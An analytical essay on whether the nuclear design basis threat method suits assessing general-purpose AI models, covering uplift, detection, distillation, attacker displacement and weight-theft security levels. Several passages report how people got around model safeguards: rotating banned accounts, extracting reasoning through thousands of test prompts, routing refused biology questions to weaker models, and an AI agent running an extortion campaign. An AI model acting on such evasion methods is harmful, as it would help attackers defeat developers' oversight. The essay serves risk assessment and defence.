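# The design basis threat and its limits for assessing general-purpose AI

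## The design basis threat and AI capability assessment

A design basis threat (DBT) is an official description of the attackers that a nuclear facility's defences must be able to defeat. A state authority sets the description, and the operator plans the facility's fences, guards, alarms and computer defences around it. The term comes from engineering, where a design basis is the set of conditions that a structure must withstand, such as a flood of a certain height. In a DBT, the conditions are details about the attackers, such as their number, their weapons and whether an employee is helping them.

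A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, that can write software or explain laboratory procedures can do so for a criminal as well as for a student. Developers and governments therefore want to know how dangerous these models are. Nuclear regulators have spent decades deciding how much protection is enough against attacks that have not yet happened, so their methods are a natural place to look. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, examined seven American security regimes, including the nuclear one, for lessons for AI developers and their regulators. It focused on how to get companies to adopt security standards. Whether a DBT could also help to judge how dangerous a model is depends on how the method works.

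### How a state derives a design basis threat

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published the international guidance on the method, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, in 2021. The guidance does not bind member states, though many follow it. Its glossary defines a design basis threat (DBT) as the attributes and characteristics of the insiders and outsiders who might attempt "unauthorized removal or sabotage", and against whom a designer builds and evaluates a physical protection system.

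A DBT starts with a national threat assessment. Intelligence services, police, the armed forces and the nuclear regulator pool what they know about groups that might attack nuclear sites. The guide lists twenty attributes to consider for each group, including funding, explosives and willingness to die. An authority then turns the assessment into a DBT in five steps.

The authority first screens the groups in the assessment. It identifies the targets where a malicious act could have radiological consequences that the state has defined as unacceptable, and checks each group against them. It may drop a group that lacks the capability for such an act. It may also drop a group that has the capability but neither the motive nor the intention, although the IAEA urges caution here because data on intentions may not deserve much confidence. The authority should not exclude a group on the grounds that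 existing guards and fences would stop it. If the DBT left out the attackers whom a certain fence keeps away, the operator could later read the DBT, see no need for the fence and take it down.

Next the authority collates the attributes of the remaining groups and sorts them into types. The attributes define each type, and any labels, such as "terrorists" or "criminals", are only for convenience. Each type must combine attributes that could realistically occur in a single adversary. Combining the largest team seen in one group with the best explosives seen in another would describe an attacker who does not exist.

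The third step adjusts the estimated threat for policy, and it depends less on intelligence than on what a society will pay for. Conservatism can raise the assumed capabilities, because the authority may want to allow for gaps in the data, growth in the threat over the life of the plant, or attributes on which it has no intelligence. Cost–benefit considerations can lower them. The authority may weigh the facility's benefits to society against the harm a successful attack would do and what protection costs, and compare this with the protection of chemicals, explosives or biological agents that could do similar damage. The state also has to set a ceiling above which it, rather than the operator, has the main responsibility for defence. An attack above that ceiling is a beyond-design-basis threat.

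In the fourth step, the authority tailors the description to the facility. It considers the site's location, accessibility, layout and operation, along with any local threats. For a shipment, it considers the route and mode of transport. Finally, it takes comments from other authorities and affected parties, and the one authority that the state has put in charge settles the text.

An appendix to the guide contains a model DBT, which is a table with the values left blank. The authority fills in one column for armed attackers and another for unarmed ones. The table below is a shortened version.

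| Attribute | What the authority fills in |
|---|---|
| Theft | Yes or no |
| Sabotage | Yes or no |
| Number of attackers | A number |
| Funding | Low or high |
| Insider support | Active or passive; violent or non-violent |
| Tactics | Stealth, force or both |
| Weapons (armed attackers only) | Automatic or semiautomatic weapons, side arms, knives |
| Tools | Power tools, hand tools, tools available on the site |
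| Software tools | Standard tools, malware, tools of the attackers' own making |
| Persistence | Long-term attack, repeated attack or both |

The only acts on the form are theft and sabotage. Nearly every other row describes what the attackers bring with them, though one exception is the tools they find on the site. States treat a completed DBT as sensitive information because an attacker could learn from it how strong a force the defenders have planned for.

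### Documents that a design basis threat is easy to confuse with

The national threat assessment comes before the DBT and covers the whole country. It evaluates the motives, intentions and capabilities of credible adversaries. At that stage, nobody has decided which of them a particular operator has to stop.

An attack scenario is built from the DBT. Suppose a DBT specifies six armed outsiders with power tools and one passive insider. A scenario puts these people on a route through a real site and sets out which fence they cut, how long the fence and the vault door delay them, and how likely the sensors are to detect them. According to the IAEA, the scenarios should cover all credible combinations of the attributes in the DBT, including a cyber-attack that helps a physical one. The operator develops the scenarios with the regulator and then designs defences that are effective against them.

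A representative threat statement describes attackers in less detail than a DBT and is not tailored to a single facility. The regulator uses it to write prescriptive rules, which operators carry out without seeing any threat information. In the guide's example of highly radioactive sources, a regulator could use a representative threat statement to write general rules for storing all sources of the highest category, while an operator could use a DBT to design and evaluate the protection of one specific source. The DBT gives greater assurance that the protection is sufficient, but it requires more money and competence from both regulator and operator, so states tend to reserve it for sites where a successful attack would do the most damage.

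The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had DBTs in its regulations since 1979. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it revised them to cover, among other things, multiple coordinated groups, suicide attacks and cyber threats. The DBTs apply to commercial power reactors and to fuel-cycle plants in the highest security category. Each licensee develops a defensive strategy for its own site, which the NRC reviews and approves.

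### How an AI capability assessment works

A capability assessment examines whether an AI model can do, or help people do, things that could cause severe harm. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for developers of the most advanced models, describes current practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. These assessments usually cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyber operations, and AI systems that carry out AI research on their own.

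The assessment has five linked parts: a threat model, a critical capability, a threshold, a test and a decision. The threat model describes who might cause a harm, by what steps and with what means. The critical capability is the skill required by those steps that the person most lacks. The threshold is the point at which a model has too much of that skill, and the test measures the model against it. Someone then decides whether to release the model and with what safeguards. Safeguards are measures that limit harmful use, such as training the model to refuse, classifiers that catch dangerous requests, account checks and restricted access.

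In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) work through an example from cybersecurity. They start by asking who will use the result, because every later step depends on it. In their example, an official must decide whether to allow an AI system to be deployed. The official worries that software developers with no background in cybersecurity could use it to attack critical infrastructure, and considers only insiders, meaning developers who already work at these facilities. That assumption shortens the list of things to test. An insider can program and knows the plant, so help with general programming or with finding public information about the target would make little difference. But the insider cannot move from one computer in the network to more important ones while running malicious code, so this becomes the critical capability. They propose a threshold: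 the system produces code that spreads through the network and does damage, such as wiping a server, in 10 per cent of attempts. Testers could run that code against the security products the infrastructure uses. Experts then study the results and decide about deployment.

The number in that example matters less than agreeing on it early. Gekker and colleagues want a threshold that is easy to measure, corresponds closely to the threat model, and lets experts agree from the results whether the model has crossed it. They would much rather people argue about the threshold while designing the test than when a company is waiting to release a product.

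A capability can be impressive without being dangerous. Musheno, in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written for the think tank CSIS, ties danger to a constraint: a capability becomes dangerous when it materially weakens something that stood between a specified actor and a harmful outcome. The usual measure of this is uplift, which is how much more an actor can do with a model than with the tools already available. For a single task one can write it as a subtraction:

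uplift = success rate with the model and existing tools − success rate with existing tools alone

Suppose 10 in 100 novices complete a laboratory task with textbooks and a search engine, and 25 in 100 complete it when they also have the model. The uplift on that task is 15 percentage points. If 25 in 100 also completed it without the model, there would be no uplift.

Developers do not measure this directly for every model because trials with people are slow and expensive. The Frontier Model Forum describes cheaper methods. In a relative assessment, the developer compares a new model with an older one already judged safe enough to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on the relevant tests, the developer may not need to assess it further. In a bottleneck assessment, domain experts identify a skill whose absence stops most would-be attackers, and testers check whether the model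 supplies it. A threat simulation comes closest to the subtraction above. Novices attempt a harmless imitation of an attack's core steps, some with the model and some without, and testers compare their success rates.

Uplift can be hard to measure even for attacks on nuclear plants, a subject with plenty of experts. In 2025, the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation and the Frontier Model Forum brought nuclear-security experts and AI developers together to discuss how a model might help someone steal nuclear material or sabotage a facility. Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, report that the main worry was information that is already public. Licence applications, environmental studies and court papers contain many details about nuclear sites, but they are too long and technical for most attackers to exploit. A model that reads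 and combines them might help even a less capable group find a weak target. Some of the experts objected that earlier systems could also search large amounts of data, and the meetings did not settle how much the newest models add. A later industry paper, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), also calls it inherently difficult to determine whether such models could substantially increase nuclear risks.

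### Where the two methods look alike

Both procedures assume a particular attacker to narrow the problem. A DBT leaves out groups that could never cause a serious release of radiation. In the cybersecurity example, assuming the attacker was an insider removed reconnaissance from the list of skills to test. A vaguer description of the attacker would have made the list longer and the test less informative.

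Both assessments also set existing safeguards aside at first. The nuclear authority does not take existing fences into account when it judges what attackers could do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar order of work at Google DeepMind. The company first checks whether a model with no safeguards in place has the capability to cause severe harm. If it does not, the developer can make an inability safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe because it could not do the damage. If it does, the model needs safeguards against misuse, and a red team then tests them by trying to get around them. Shah and colleagues would give the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker might put in much more effort. A nuclear authority adds similar conservatism in its policy step.

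Both fields also set a fixed standard, so everyone involved in a decision knows in advance what would meet it. An operator may run the plant if its plan defeats the DBT, and a developer may release a model without further safeguards if the model stays under the threshold.

The two procedures are less alike in what they test. At a nuclear site, the procedure treats the attacker as fixed and tests the site's defences. An AI assessment tests the model, which an attacker would use. On the IAEA's form, the model would go in the rows for tools and expertise, along with power drills and malware, rather than where the reactor goes.

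### The case against using a design basis threat for AI

When a regulator approves a site's security plan under a DBT, it accepts a claim of roughly this form: for every credible scenario that one can build from the attackers in the description, the defences will detect them and delay them long enough for a response to succeed. That is a claim about the described attackers. To get from there to the conclusion that the protection is good enough, one has to assume something more about the asset and the world around it. The IAEA does not set these assumptions out as a list, but its procedure relies on them. A DBT is an adequate standard only if:

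1. the asset has a boundary that the defender controls;
2. the attacker's ability does not depend on the asset;
3. the malicious acts form a closed list;
4. the threat changes more slowly than the authority revises its description.

The argument against carrying the method over is that general-purpose models break all four conditions.

The scenarios require a boundary because delay times and detection rates are meaningful only if the attacker has to get past barriers and sensors that the operator controls. Nuclear material sits behind such barriers, but an AI developer can give up this control altogether by releasing an open-weight model. Anyone can then download the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, and run it. Lackner and Kara warn that a malicious actor can then easily disable its safeguards.

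The authority can write down the attackers' skills first and judge the defences afterwards because those skills don't depend on the asset. Building a reactor does not make local criminals better at burglary, but an AI model may make attackers more capable. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) opens with a criminal of limited technical skill who, in early 2025, used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations within a month. The agent scanned thousands of network entry points, broke into company networks, wrote malware that evaded detection and composed ransom notes demanding up to $500,000. A profile based on the man's own skills would have badly underestimated what he could do. The case is only an illustration and does not measure uplift, since nobody knows how far he would have got with ordinary criminal tools.

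Nuclear regulators worry that an attacker will either take the material away or cause a release of radiation where it is, so the form needs only theft and sabotage on its closed list. A general-purpose model is not tied to a single kind of harm. Gekker and colleagues consider it often unfeasible to define all threat models in advance, and recommend refining them during testing. Shah and colleagues sort the risks into misuse, misalignment (the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent), mistakes, and structural risks that arise among many people and systems. They state that even these broad areas are not exhaustive.

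A description of the attacker is useful only while it remains roughly true. The IAEA suggests a review every 12 to 18 months, for example, and sooner when events require it. Even for protecting nuclear sites, where the method is normally used, Lackner and Kara doubt that a static checklist can keep up with the capabilities of frontier models.

Since each condition is necessary, the failure of any one would show that a DBT cannot be an adequate standard for general-purpose models. It is less clear what counts as failure, because nuclear sites do not meet the conditions perfectly either. The IAEA tells states to consider drones and missiles launched from a distance, remote cyber-attacks, and malware that arrives through a supplier, none of which requires the attacker to cross the site's perimeter. An insider gets much of his or her ability from the site itself. These departures are limited,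 though, and an authority can write them into the DBT as further attributes. For AI, the question is whether the departures are so large that one could defeat every attacker in the description and still know little about how dangerous the model is.

Parts of the DBT method would remain useful even if this argument fully succeeded. The four conditions concern the DBT as a standard of sufficiency, which lets a regulator say that a site has done enough. Not all four are needed to specify the attacker, have a regulator set a baseline, or revise an assessment on a schedule. In the cybersecurity example, the official had no closed list of harms and no perimeter around the model, but the testers still knew what to measure because the attacker was assumed to be an insider.

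## Protecting a site and assessing a capability that leaves it

The first of the four conditions is a boundary that the defender controls. At a nuclear site, that boundary lets the operator quantify how well the defences work.

### What a boundary makes calculable

Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, taught the calculation in an international training course. *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (Matter, 2007), from the course notes, treats a facility as a set of concentric areas around a target, with a layer of protection between each area and the next. A thief has to get through the outer fence, then into the building, the room and finally the vault. Each layer offers several ways through, such as a gate, a door or the wall itself, and each way has a probability of detection and a delay time. A path to the target consists of one way through each layer.

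For the defence to succeed, guards must arrive in sufficient numbers before the attackers finish, which Matter calls interruption. They must then stop the attackers, which he calls neutralisation. The effectiveness of the defences along a path is the product of the two probabilities:

P_E = P_I × P_N

P_I is the probability of interruption, and P_N is the probability that the guards win once they have interrupted the attack.

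Only early detections count towards P_I. Suppose the guards need three minutes to reach the vault. A sensor on the fence has a 0.9 chance of detecting intruders who still have eight minutes of work ahead of them. A sensor on the building door has a 0.5 chance, with five minutes of work left. A sensor inside the vault never misses anyone, but by then the intruders need only one more minute. The door is the critical detection point, the last place where a detection still gives the guards enough time. The vault sensor adds nothing to P_I, however good it is. If the fence and door sensors fail independently of each other, intruders get past both unnoticed with probability 0.1 × 0.5, so

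P_I = 1 − (1 − 0.9)(1 − 0.5) = 0.95

If guards who arrive in time win 80 per cent of the fights, P_E = 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76.

The attackers choose the path, so the site is only as well protected as its weakest path. If another path into the building had only the 0.5 sensor, P_E for that path, and therefore for the whole site, would be 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

Matter's slides describe this way of estimating P_E along a path as "now-discredited" and include it for teaching. Practising analysts develop the most vulnerable paths into detailed attack scenarios and test those with computer simulations and mock attacks. Their results are more realistic but still depend on a particular site with a known layout.

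To get from effectiveness to risk, Sandia adds two terms. Jaeger, in *Engineered Surety Using the Risk Equation (EnSURE)*, gives the formula as

R = P_A × (1 − P_E) × C

where P_A is the likelihood of an attack and C is its consequence. The middle term is the chance that an attack succeeds, which is 0.24 in the example. Natha (2012), in *Nuclear Security*, a later Sandia course, warns that nobody knows the probability of attack. An operator can often manage without it. Raising P_E from 0.76 to 0.88 cuts the chance of success from 0.24 to 0.12 and so halves the risk, whatever P_A and C may be, provided that the new defences change neither of them. This is a large part of what makes a DBT useful, since nobody has to predict when the attackers will come.

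### The same terms for a model used by millions

Suppose a developer runs a model on its own servers and millions of people use it over the internet. One of them has the model write malware and uses it to break into a hospital's network. Nobody attacked the developer's data centre. The user had an account, and the damage happened at a site the developer has never seen.

The concept of interruption still applies here because the developer has its own detection points, such as account checks, a classifier that screens requests, and investigators who look for patterns across accounts. A classifier can block a request before the answer goes out. An investigator who finds the account a week later is too late, like the vault sensor, if the user needed only one answer, but may be early enough if the attack takes months of help. P_I therefore depends on how much help the attack requires, which the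 developer seldom knows.

Neutralisation means less for an AI developer than for a guarded site. For Matter, it ends with the attackers surrendering, fleeing or being captured, whereas a developer can close an account. In May 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude from countries where the company offers no service. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the operator regained access within days and was soon developing the platform further under new identities.

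The likelihood of attack may be the one term that an AI developer knows better than a nuclear operator does. Attacks on reactors are too rare to provide much statistical data, whereas a large AI company sees attempted misuse all the time. But it sees only the attempts that it recognises on its own service.

The consequence is much harder to estimate than at a nuclear site, where the operator knows how much material is in the vault. The same piece of malware might do nothing to a company with updated software and good backups, and shut down another for weeks. Anthropic describes criminals who broke into a single software provider and used that access to take data from roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. An assessor who had tested the model beforehand could hardly have predicted that number.

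The risk formula does still work for the hospital. Its security staff can estimate their own P_E and include the model among the attackers' tools. To assess the model itself, one would have to do this for everyone whom an attacker might target:

added risk = the sum, over all potential victims, of (risk with the model − risk without it)

This is the uplift calculation with expected harm in place of success rates. P_E and C differ for each victim, and the developer controls neither. Nobody can fill in those values for millions of organisations, which is one reason assessors measure success on a task instead.

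In Natha's course, a component criterion sets a standard for one part of the defences, such as a 95 per cent probability that a perimeter detects a running intruder. Natha lists as a disadvantage that this approach does not measure the whole system's performance. The share of dangerous requests that a classifier catches is also a component criterion. A developer can raise that share and report it honestly, but it does not account for people who get the same capability somewhere else.

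### Four ways a capability leaves its developer

A capability can reach people beyond the developer's control through permitted use, open release of the weights, distillation, or independent development by others. Thieves can also steal the weights, but that is a break-in, which site security has methods to address.

The service exists for permitted use, in which the safeguards let a customer's request through and the answer leaves the site. Anthropic describes two research projects that used Claude to redesign venoms and toxins, largely to find new medicines, though the same work could produce new poisons. The company's biological classifier let most of this work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic banned the accounts because the users were in unsupported regions, not because of the research.

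Even fraud can look like permitted use to the developer. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. The studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and neither the deception nor the charging scheme was visible in the exchanges, so a classifier that reads one exchange at a time would have had little to detect.

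A developer that openly releases a model gives up all its detection points, so it has to take any measures against misuse before publication. A safeguard that would favour hosting a model should count for very little in a decision to release its weights.

In distillation, a developer copies capability from a strong model by collecting many of its responses and training a weaker model to imitate them. Companies do this legitimately to make cheaper models. Anthropic uses the term "illicit distillation" for covert, large-scale campaigns to copy another company's model without authorisation, and it attributes such campaigns against Claude to seven laboratories in China.

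By Anthropic's account, the largest campaign came from Alibaba, the company behind the Qwen models. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, an average of about 1.6 million a day, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. The operators added a fixed instruction to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning before answering, then used the transcripts to train Qwen. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators moved their traffic to another. The other campaigns for which Anthropic gives totals were smaller, ranging from over 400,000 exchanges in 20 days for Xiaomi to over 23 million in three months for Moonshot. SenseTime also bought conversations from data vendors, who had obtained them through services that passed users' requests to Claude and logged the answers.

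A nuclear inspector would have found nothing missing, since the weights never left Anthropic's control. But Anthropic's research found that fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected can significantly improve the skills they targeted, including coding, logical reasoning and the use of software tools. If that is right, the operators had enough material before Anthropic stopped them, so the response came after what Matter calls the critical detection point.

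Blocking dangerous answers does not solve this problem either. Anthropic reports that a distilled model can help people achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over across fields. The distilled model lacks the original's safeguards, so a developer could run a very good biology classifier and still contribute to a rival model that can help people achieve dangerous biological capabilities.

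These are one company's claims about its competitors, so they deserve some caution. The counts also measure traffic, which is a poor guide to how much the copies learned. Anthropic's evidence is good enough to show that a capability can leave in this way while the weights stay in place, but it does not establish how much dangerous capability left.

A capability can be developed independently without anything leaving the original developer's site. Another laboratory can train a model with the same skill, or programmers can rebuild the software that makes a model useful for an attack. In November 2025, Anthropic described how a suspected state-sponsored group had organised largely autonomous cyber-attacks with Claude. By September 2026, it had found the same way of working among every class of attacker that it investigated. Anyone can now download much of the software needed to work this way,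 without stealing it from Anthropic, from public projects such as PentAGI, a framework for running AI agents in offensive security. A reactor's guards likewise cannot influence whether another country enriches its own uranium, and no regulator would use a DBT to assess that danger.

### How nuclear security treats material that has left

The IAEA limits its DBT guide to material under regulatory control and the associated facilities and activities. For material outside that control, it refers states to a separate guide, *Risk Informed Approach for Nuclear Security Measures* (2015). That guide covers material that is present without proper authorisation, either because controls failed or because they never existed. The material might be stolen, lost or abandoned, or someone might find it by chance before anyone has reported it missing.

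An operator cannot design protection for material whose location is unknown, so the IAEA assigns the threat assessment to state authorities. They first identify who might want to use such material and what those people could obtain, at home or abroad. They then identify targets, which could be anywhere in the country and may attract an attacker because they are easy to hit or because the consequences would be severe. Possible acts include scattering radioactive material with explosives, leaving a radiation source where it will irradiate passers-by, and setting off a crude nuclear weapon.

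The authorities then estimate how likely each act is, how likely it is to succeed and how much harm it would do. They use those estimates to decide which measures should get money and staff first. The guide's appendices work through the whole process for an invented country and show two ways to assess the threats, one with written narratives and one with rankings. The IAEA wants the assessments updated periodically and suggests that states may time the updates to fit their budgets.

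This procedure uses threat, vulnerability and consequence, as the risk formula for a site does, but the vulnerability is that of potential targets across the country. A DBT gives the operator a standard to meet, whereas the risk-informed approach gives the state a list of priorities. An official can never declare that the country has done enough on the grounds that it can defeat every attacker in the description.

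Much of this would suit open-weight models. An assessor could assume that attackers have the model, ask which targets it makes easier to attack, and recommend where to spend money on defence. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the assessor might recommend fixing hospital systems before car park systems. Responsibility would also shift from the developer towards the state, because the developer controls neither hospital networks nor copies of the model.

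The comparison fails because radioactive material and model weights behave differently once stolen. The harm that a radioactive source can do depends on its amount, form, composition and activity, and a thief who gives away half of it has only half left. The authorities can also search for it. *Detection in a State's Interior of Nuclear and Other Radioactive Material* (2024), a notice from the World Nuclear Transport Institute (WNTI), describes later IAEA guidance on finding such material through instrument alarms and information alerts. Once the police find a stolen source, they can secure it again. Model weights give off no radiation, a thief can share copies and still have the original, and deleting one copy leaves any others intact.

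Nuclear material out of regulatory control also differs legally from a downloaded open-weight model. The material is present without authorisation, and a state can treat its presence as a failure that needs correcting, whereas a person who downloads the model usually has the developer's permission. AI assessors could borrow the IAEA's method for prioritising targets, but its methods for finding and recovering material would be of little help.

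States use the two nuclear guides side by side. AI assessors could similarly use a site standard for the servers that hold the weights and a risk-informed assessment for what people do with the capability elsewhere. For a general-purpose model, though, the danger that officials most want to know about is largely outside the site.

### The case for drawing a boundary anyway

One could reply that this takes the word "boundary" too literally, since nuclear security already protects assets that move. Matter treats a shipment of nuclear material as a moving facility, with escorts who watch for attackers and fight them, and a truck or trailer built to delay a break-in. At Sandia, Gordon and Wyss (2005) examined whether two methods of analysis could deal with the computers that operate a site's security equipment as well as with the physical protection. If the boundary can travel with a truck or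 include a computer network, perhaps it can follow a model too.

Restricted access is the best candidate. Anthropic does not offer its Mythos models to the general public, and it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. Fable, its most capable generally available model, has stronger safeguards against cyber misuse than its other public models. Among the misuse cases Anthropic reports from between December 2025 and August 2026, only one involved Fable or a Mythos-class model. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, tried to extract Fable's cyber skills through distillation and gave up after the safeguards degraded its results.

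That is evidence that developers can control access to a particular model. A developer with a short list of verified customers could estimate something like P_I, because it would know who has access and could watch each account closely. Anthropic concludes that only trusted users should get the most advanced biological capabilities, because a classifier cannot reliably tell a drug researcher from a weapons researcher who asks the same question.

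The evidence is limited because Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects, and it publishes only a selection of the most notable cases. Fable 5 also came out during 2026, so attackers had less time with it than with the older models. Most importantly, the boundary covers only one model, so it keeps the capability scarce only until another developer offers something comparable with fewer restrictions or an open-weight model catches up.

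In *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025), Intel security researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid argue instead that defenders should begin with an AI system's assets, the components that an attacker would want to read or manipulate. They identify eight types: inputs, outputs, explanations of outputs, datasets, model parameters, hyperparameters (the settings that govern a model's design and training), the criteria for validating or monitoring the system, and the results of that validation or monitoring.

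Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues argue for their approach partly because it would save work. Existing methods check one known attack at a time against a product, so every new attack means going through the product again. They would have defenders go through it once and record what each vulnerability would let an attacker do to each asset, such as read all of it, read part of it, or infer its contents from outside. The defenders then trace the effects. For example, an attacker who can change the training data can influence the model, and one who can change an input can influence the output. When a new attack appears, the defenders check which of these abilities it requires and reuse the existing analysis.

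This gives a workable boundary even when an AI system runs on several companies' equipment. When defenders cannot inspect a component, such as a supplier's dataset, they write down and justify their assumptions about its security. The approach can also cover distillation, because it counts attempts to approximate a model's parameters as attacks on the model.

An asset-centred analysis helps protect the system and its users, but the people most at risk from a general-purpose model often don't use it. In the dating fraud, the studio did not need to tamper with any of the eight assets, because Claude received its inputs unaltered and produced the outputs it wanted. Such an analysis could show that a system is secure in every respect while a paying customer uses it to cheat thousands of strangers. That would not be a fault in the analysis, which is meant to find vulnerabilities in the AI system.

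### Attackers who move to softer targets

Even for nuclear sites, critics doubt that one can judge each site's security in isolation. *Protecting U.S. Nuclear Facilities from Terrorist Attack* (Kirkham and Kuperman, 2013) reviews the objection that terrorists respond to defences. If guards make one kind of attack harder, a group may choose another kind or attack somewhere else. The DBT approach leaves out this response because it estimates the probability of attack from historical data or expert judgement and treats it as independent of the defences.

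In the risk formula, halving the chance that an attack succeeds halves the risk only if P_A, the probability of attack, stays the same. If the attackers go elsewhere, the risk at the improved site falls by more than half, but the risk at another site rises. Each operator can therefore accurately report a lower risk at its own site while the risk to the country falls by much less.

Such displacement occurred in several of Anthropic's cases. After Zhipu gave up on Fable, its employees switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model, expressly because they judged the safeguards to be weaker. The platform for virologists sent more permissive models the biology questions that Claude would refuse, and its developers wrote a test that failed if such a question reached Claude. In a separate case, a bird flu researcher used two of Anthropic's weakest models because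 the classifiers on the stronger ones blocked that kind of work.

How much displacement matters depends on the attacker's alternatives. In the earlier laboratory example, 10 in 100 novices succeeded without a model and 25 in 100 succeeded with one. Suppose a second, unguarded model would let 20 succeed. Perfect safeguards on the first model would then lead the novices to use the second, and successes would fall from 25 to 20. The first developer could claim to have removed an uplift of 15 percentage points, but the success rate would have fallen by only 5.

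The gap can also be large, and then the safeguards achieve a good deal by forcing someone onto a much weaker model. Anthropic estimates that the bird flu researcher got mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and substantially less help than a stronger model would have given. Sending the virologists to a competitor's model may have achieved little, but one would have to test that model to find out.

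Some of the DBT's critics would replace it with game theory. A defender would estimate what each attack is worth to the attacker, from its chance of success, its consequences and the value the attacker places on them, and would then spend money to make the most rewarding attack less rewarding. Once a dangerous site was well enough protected, further money would go to softer targets. Kirkham and Kuperman conclude that game theory might not allocate resources any better than a DBT does, because governments cannot easily tell how much a terrorist group values one target over another, and many agencies would have to coordinate their budgets. Modellers also tend to assume that attackers know the defences perfectly, whereas states work hard to conceal them.

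The assumption about the attackers' knowledge is more plausible for AI. Anyone with accounts can keep trying prompts, whereas nobody can rehearse an attack on a real reactor thousands of times. Anthropic describes a laboratory that sent more than twelve thousand requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, and the laboratory then used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign. Attackers who can compare safeguards this easily can quickly find the least protected target.

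To account for this, an assessor would have to compare a new model with everything else the same attacker could use, including rival services, open-weight models and ordinary software. A single developer is badly placed to do so. Anthropic could watch Zhipu move to an older Claude model because the requests still came to its servers, but Anthropic would have had no record of a user who had gone straight to an open-weight model.

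## Where a site still matters: stolen weights and models that break out

A boundary is easiest to draw around an unreleased model's weights. They sit on known servers, and the developer decides who can reach them. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. If a DBT suits any part of AI, it should suit protecting weights from theft.

### Five classes of attacker

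In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) described the attackers that a developer might have to stop. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and sorted attacks into five classes by the resources behind them.

| Class | Typical attackers | People | Time | Budget up to | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyist hackers | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Nothing |
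| 2 | Professional hackers working alone | One, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 | Their own hacking infrastructure |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure |
| 3 | Insiders, such as a disgruntled employee | Far fewer resources than a syndicate | – | – | Access to the organisation |
| 4 | Intelligence agencies on routine operations | 100 | A year | $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
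| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Access built up over decades |

Each class has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, which is the protection needed to thwart attacks of that class. A company gets much of SL1 by using a modern cloud provider. At SL3 it must cut the number of people with access to the weights and let the rest use them only through software that makes copying difficult. At SL5 it must store the weights on a network with no outside connection, except where it needs them to serve customers. RAND also asks for more independent layers of defence at the higher levels, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

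The researchers decided which measures belonged at which level by listing 38 methods of attack and asking experts how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each one. Scores run from 1 to 5, each covering 20 percentage points. Finding and exploiting an unknown software flaw scores 2 for a lone professional (a 20 to 40 per cent chance) and 4 for a criminal syndicate. An armed break-in scores 1 for the first three classes, 2 for a state's routine operations and 4 for its top-priority operations. As a rule, a defence against a method starts at the lowest level whose class scores above 1, so defences against an armed break-in would start at SL4.

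These scores describe a single attempt against an ordinary technology company with SL1 defences. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.3 and five attempts, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83, so a method that usually fails can still be a serious threat if the attacker can keep trying.

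The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The descriptions of the attackers are therefore much better supported than the claim that a given list of measures would stop them.

### How the size of the weights slows a thief

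*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, calls weights "uniquely defensible assets". The files are terabytes in size, so nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation, and a large transfer is hard to hide. But AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* argues that copying such files would be trivial for someone with unthrottled access. Both can be right, because size only protects the weights if the developer limits how fast data can leave.

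Such a limit gives an AI site something like the delay time of a vault door:

delay = size of the file ÷ maximum outbound rate

Suppose the weights take up two terabytes. A thief could copy them in about 33 minutes over a connection that carries one gigabyte a second. If the hardware limits outgoing data to one megabyte a second, the same theft takes 23 days, and the security team has most of that time to notice and cut the connection. The limit holds even if the thief has defeated every password and permission. It does not apply to someone who walks out with a storage device, so the site still needs searches at the door.

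RAND includes hardware limits on output from SL4 upwards, though its experts disagreed about them. Some considered them an extremely useful defence that would do little harm to legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm it. For example, a tight limit could make it impossible to train one model across several data centres, which requires moving large amounts of data between them.

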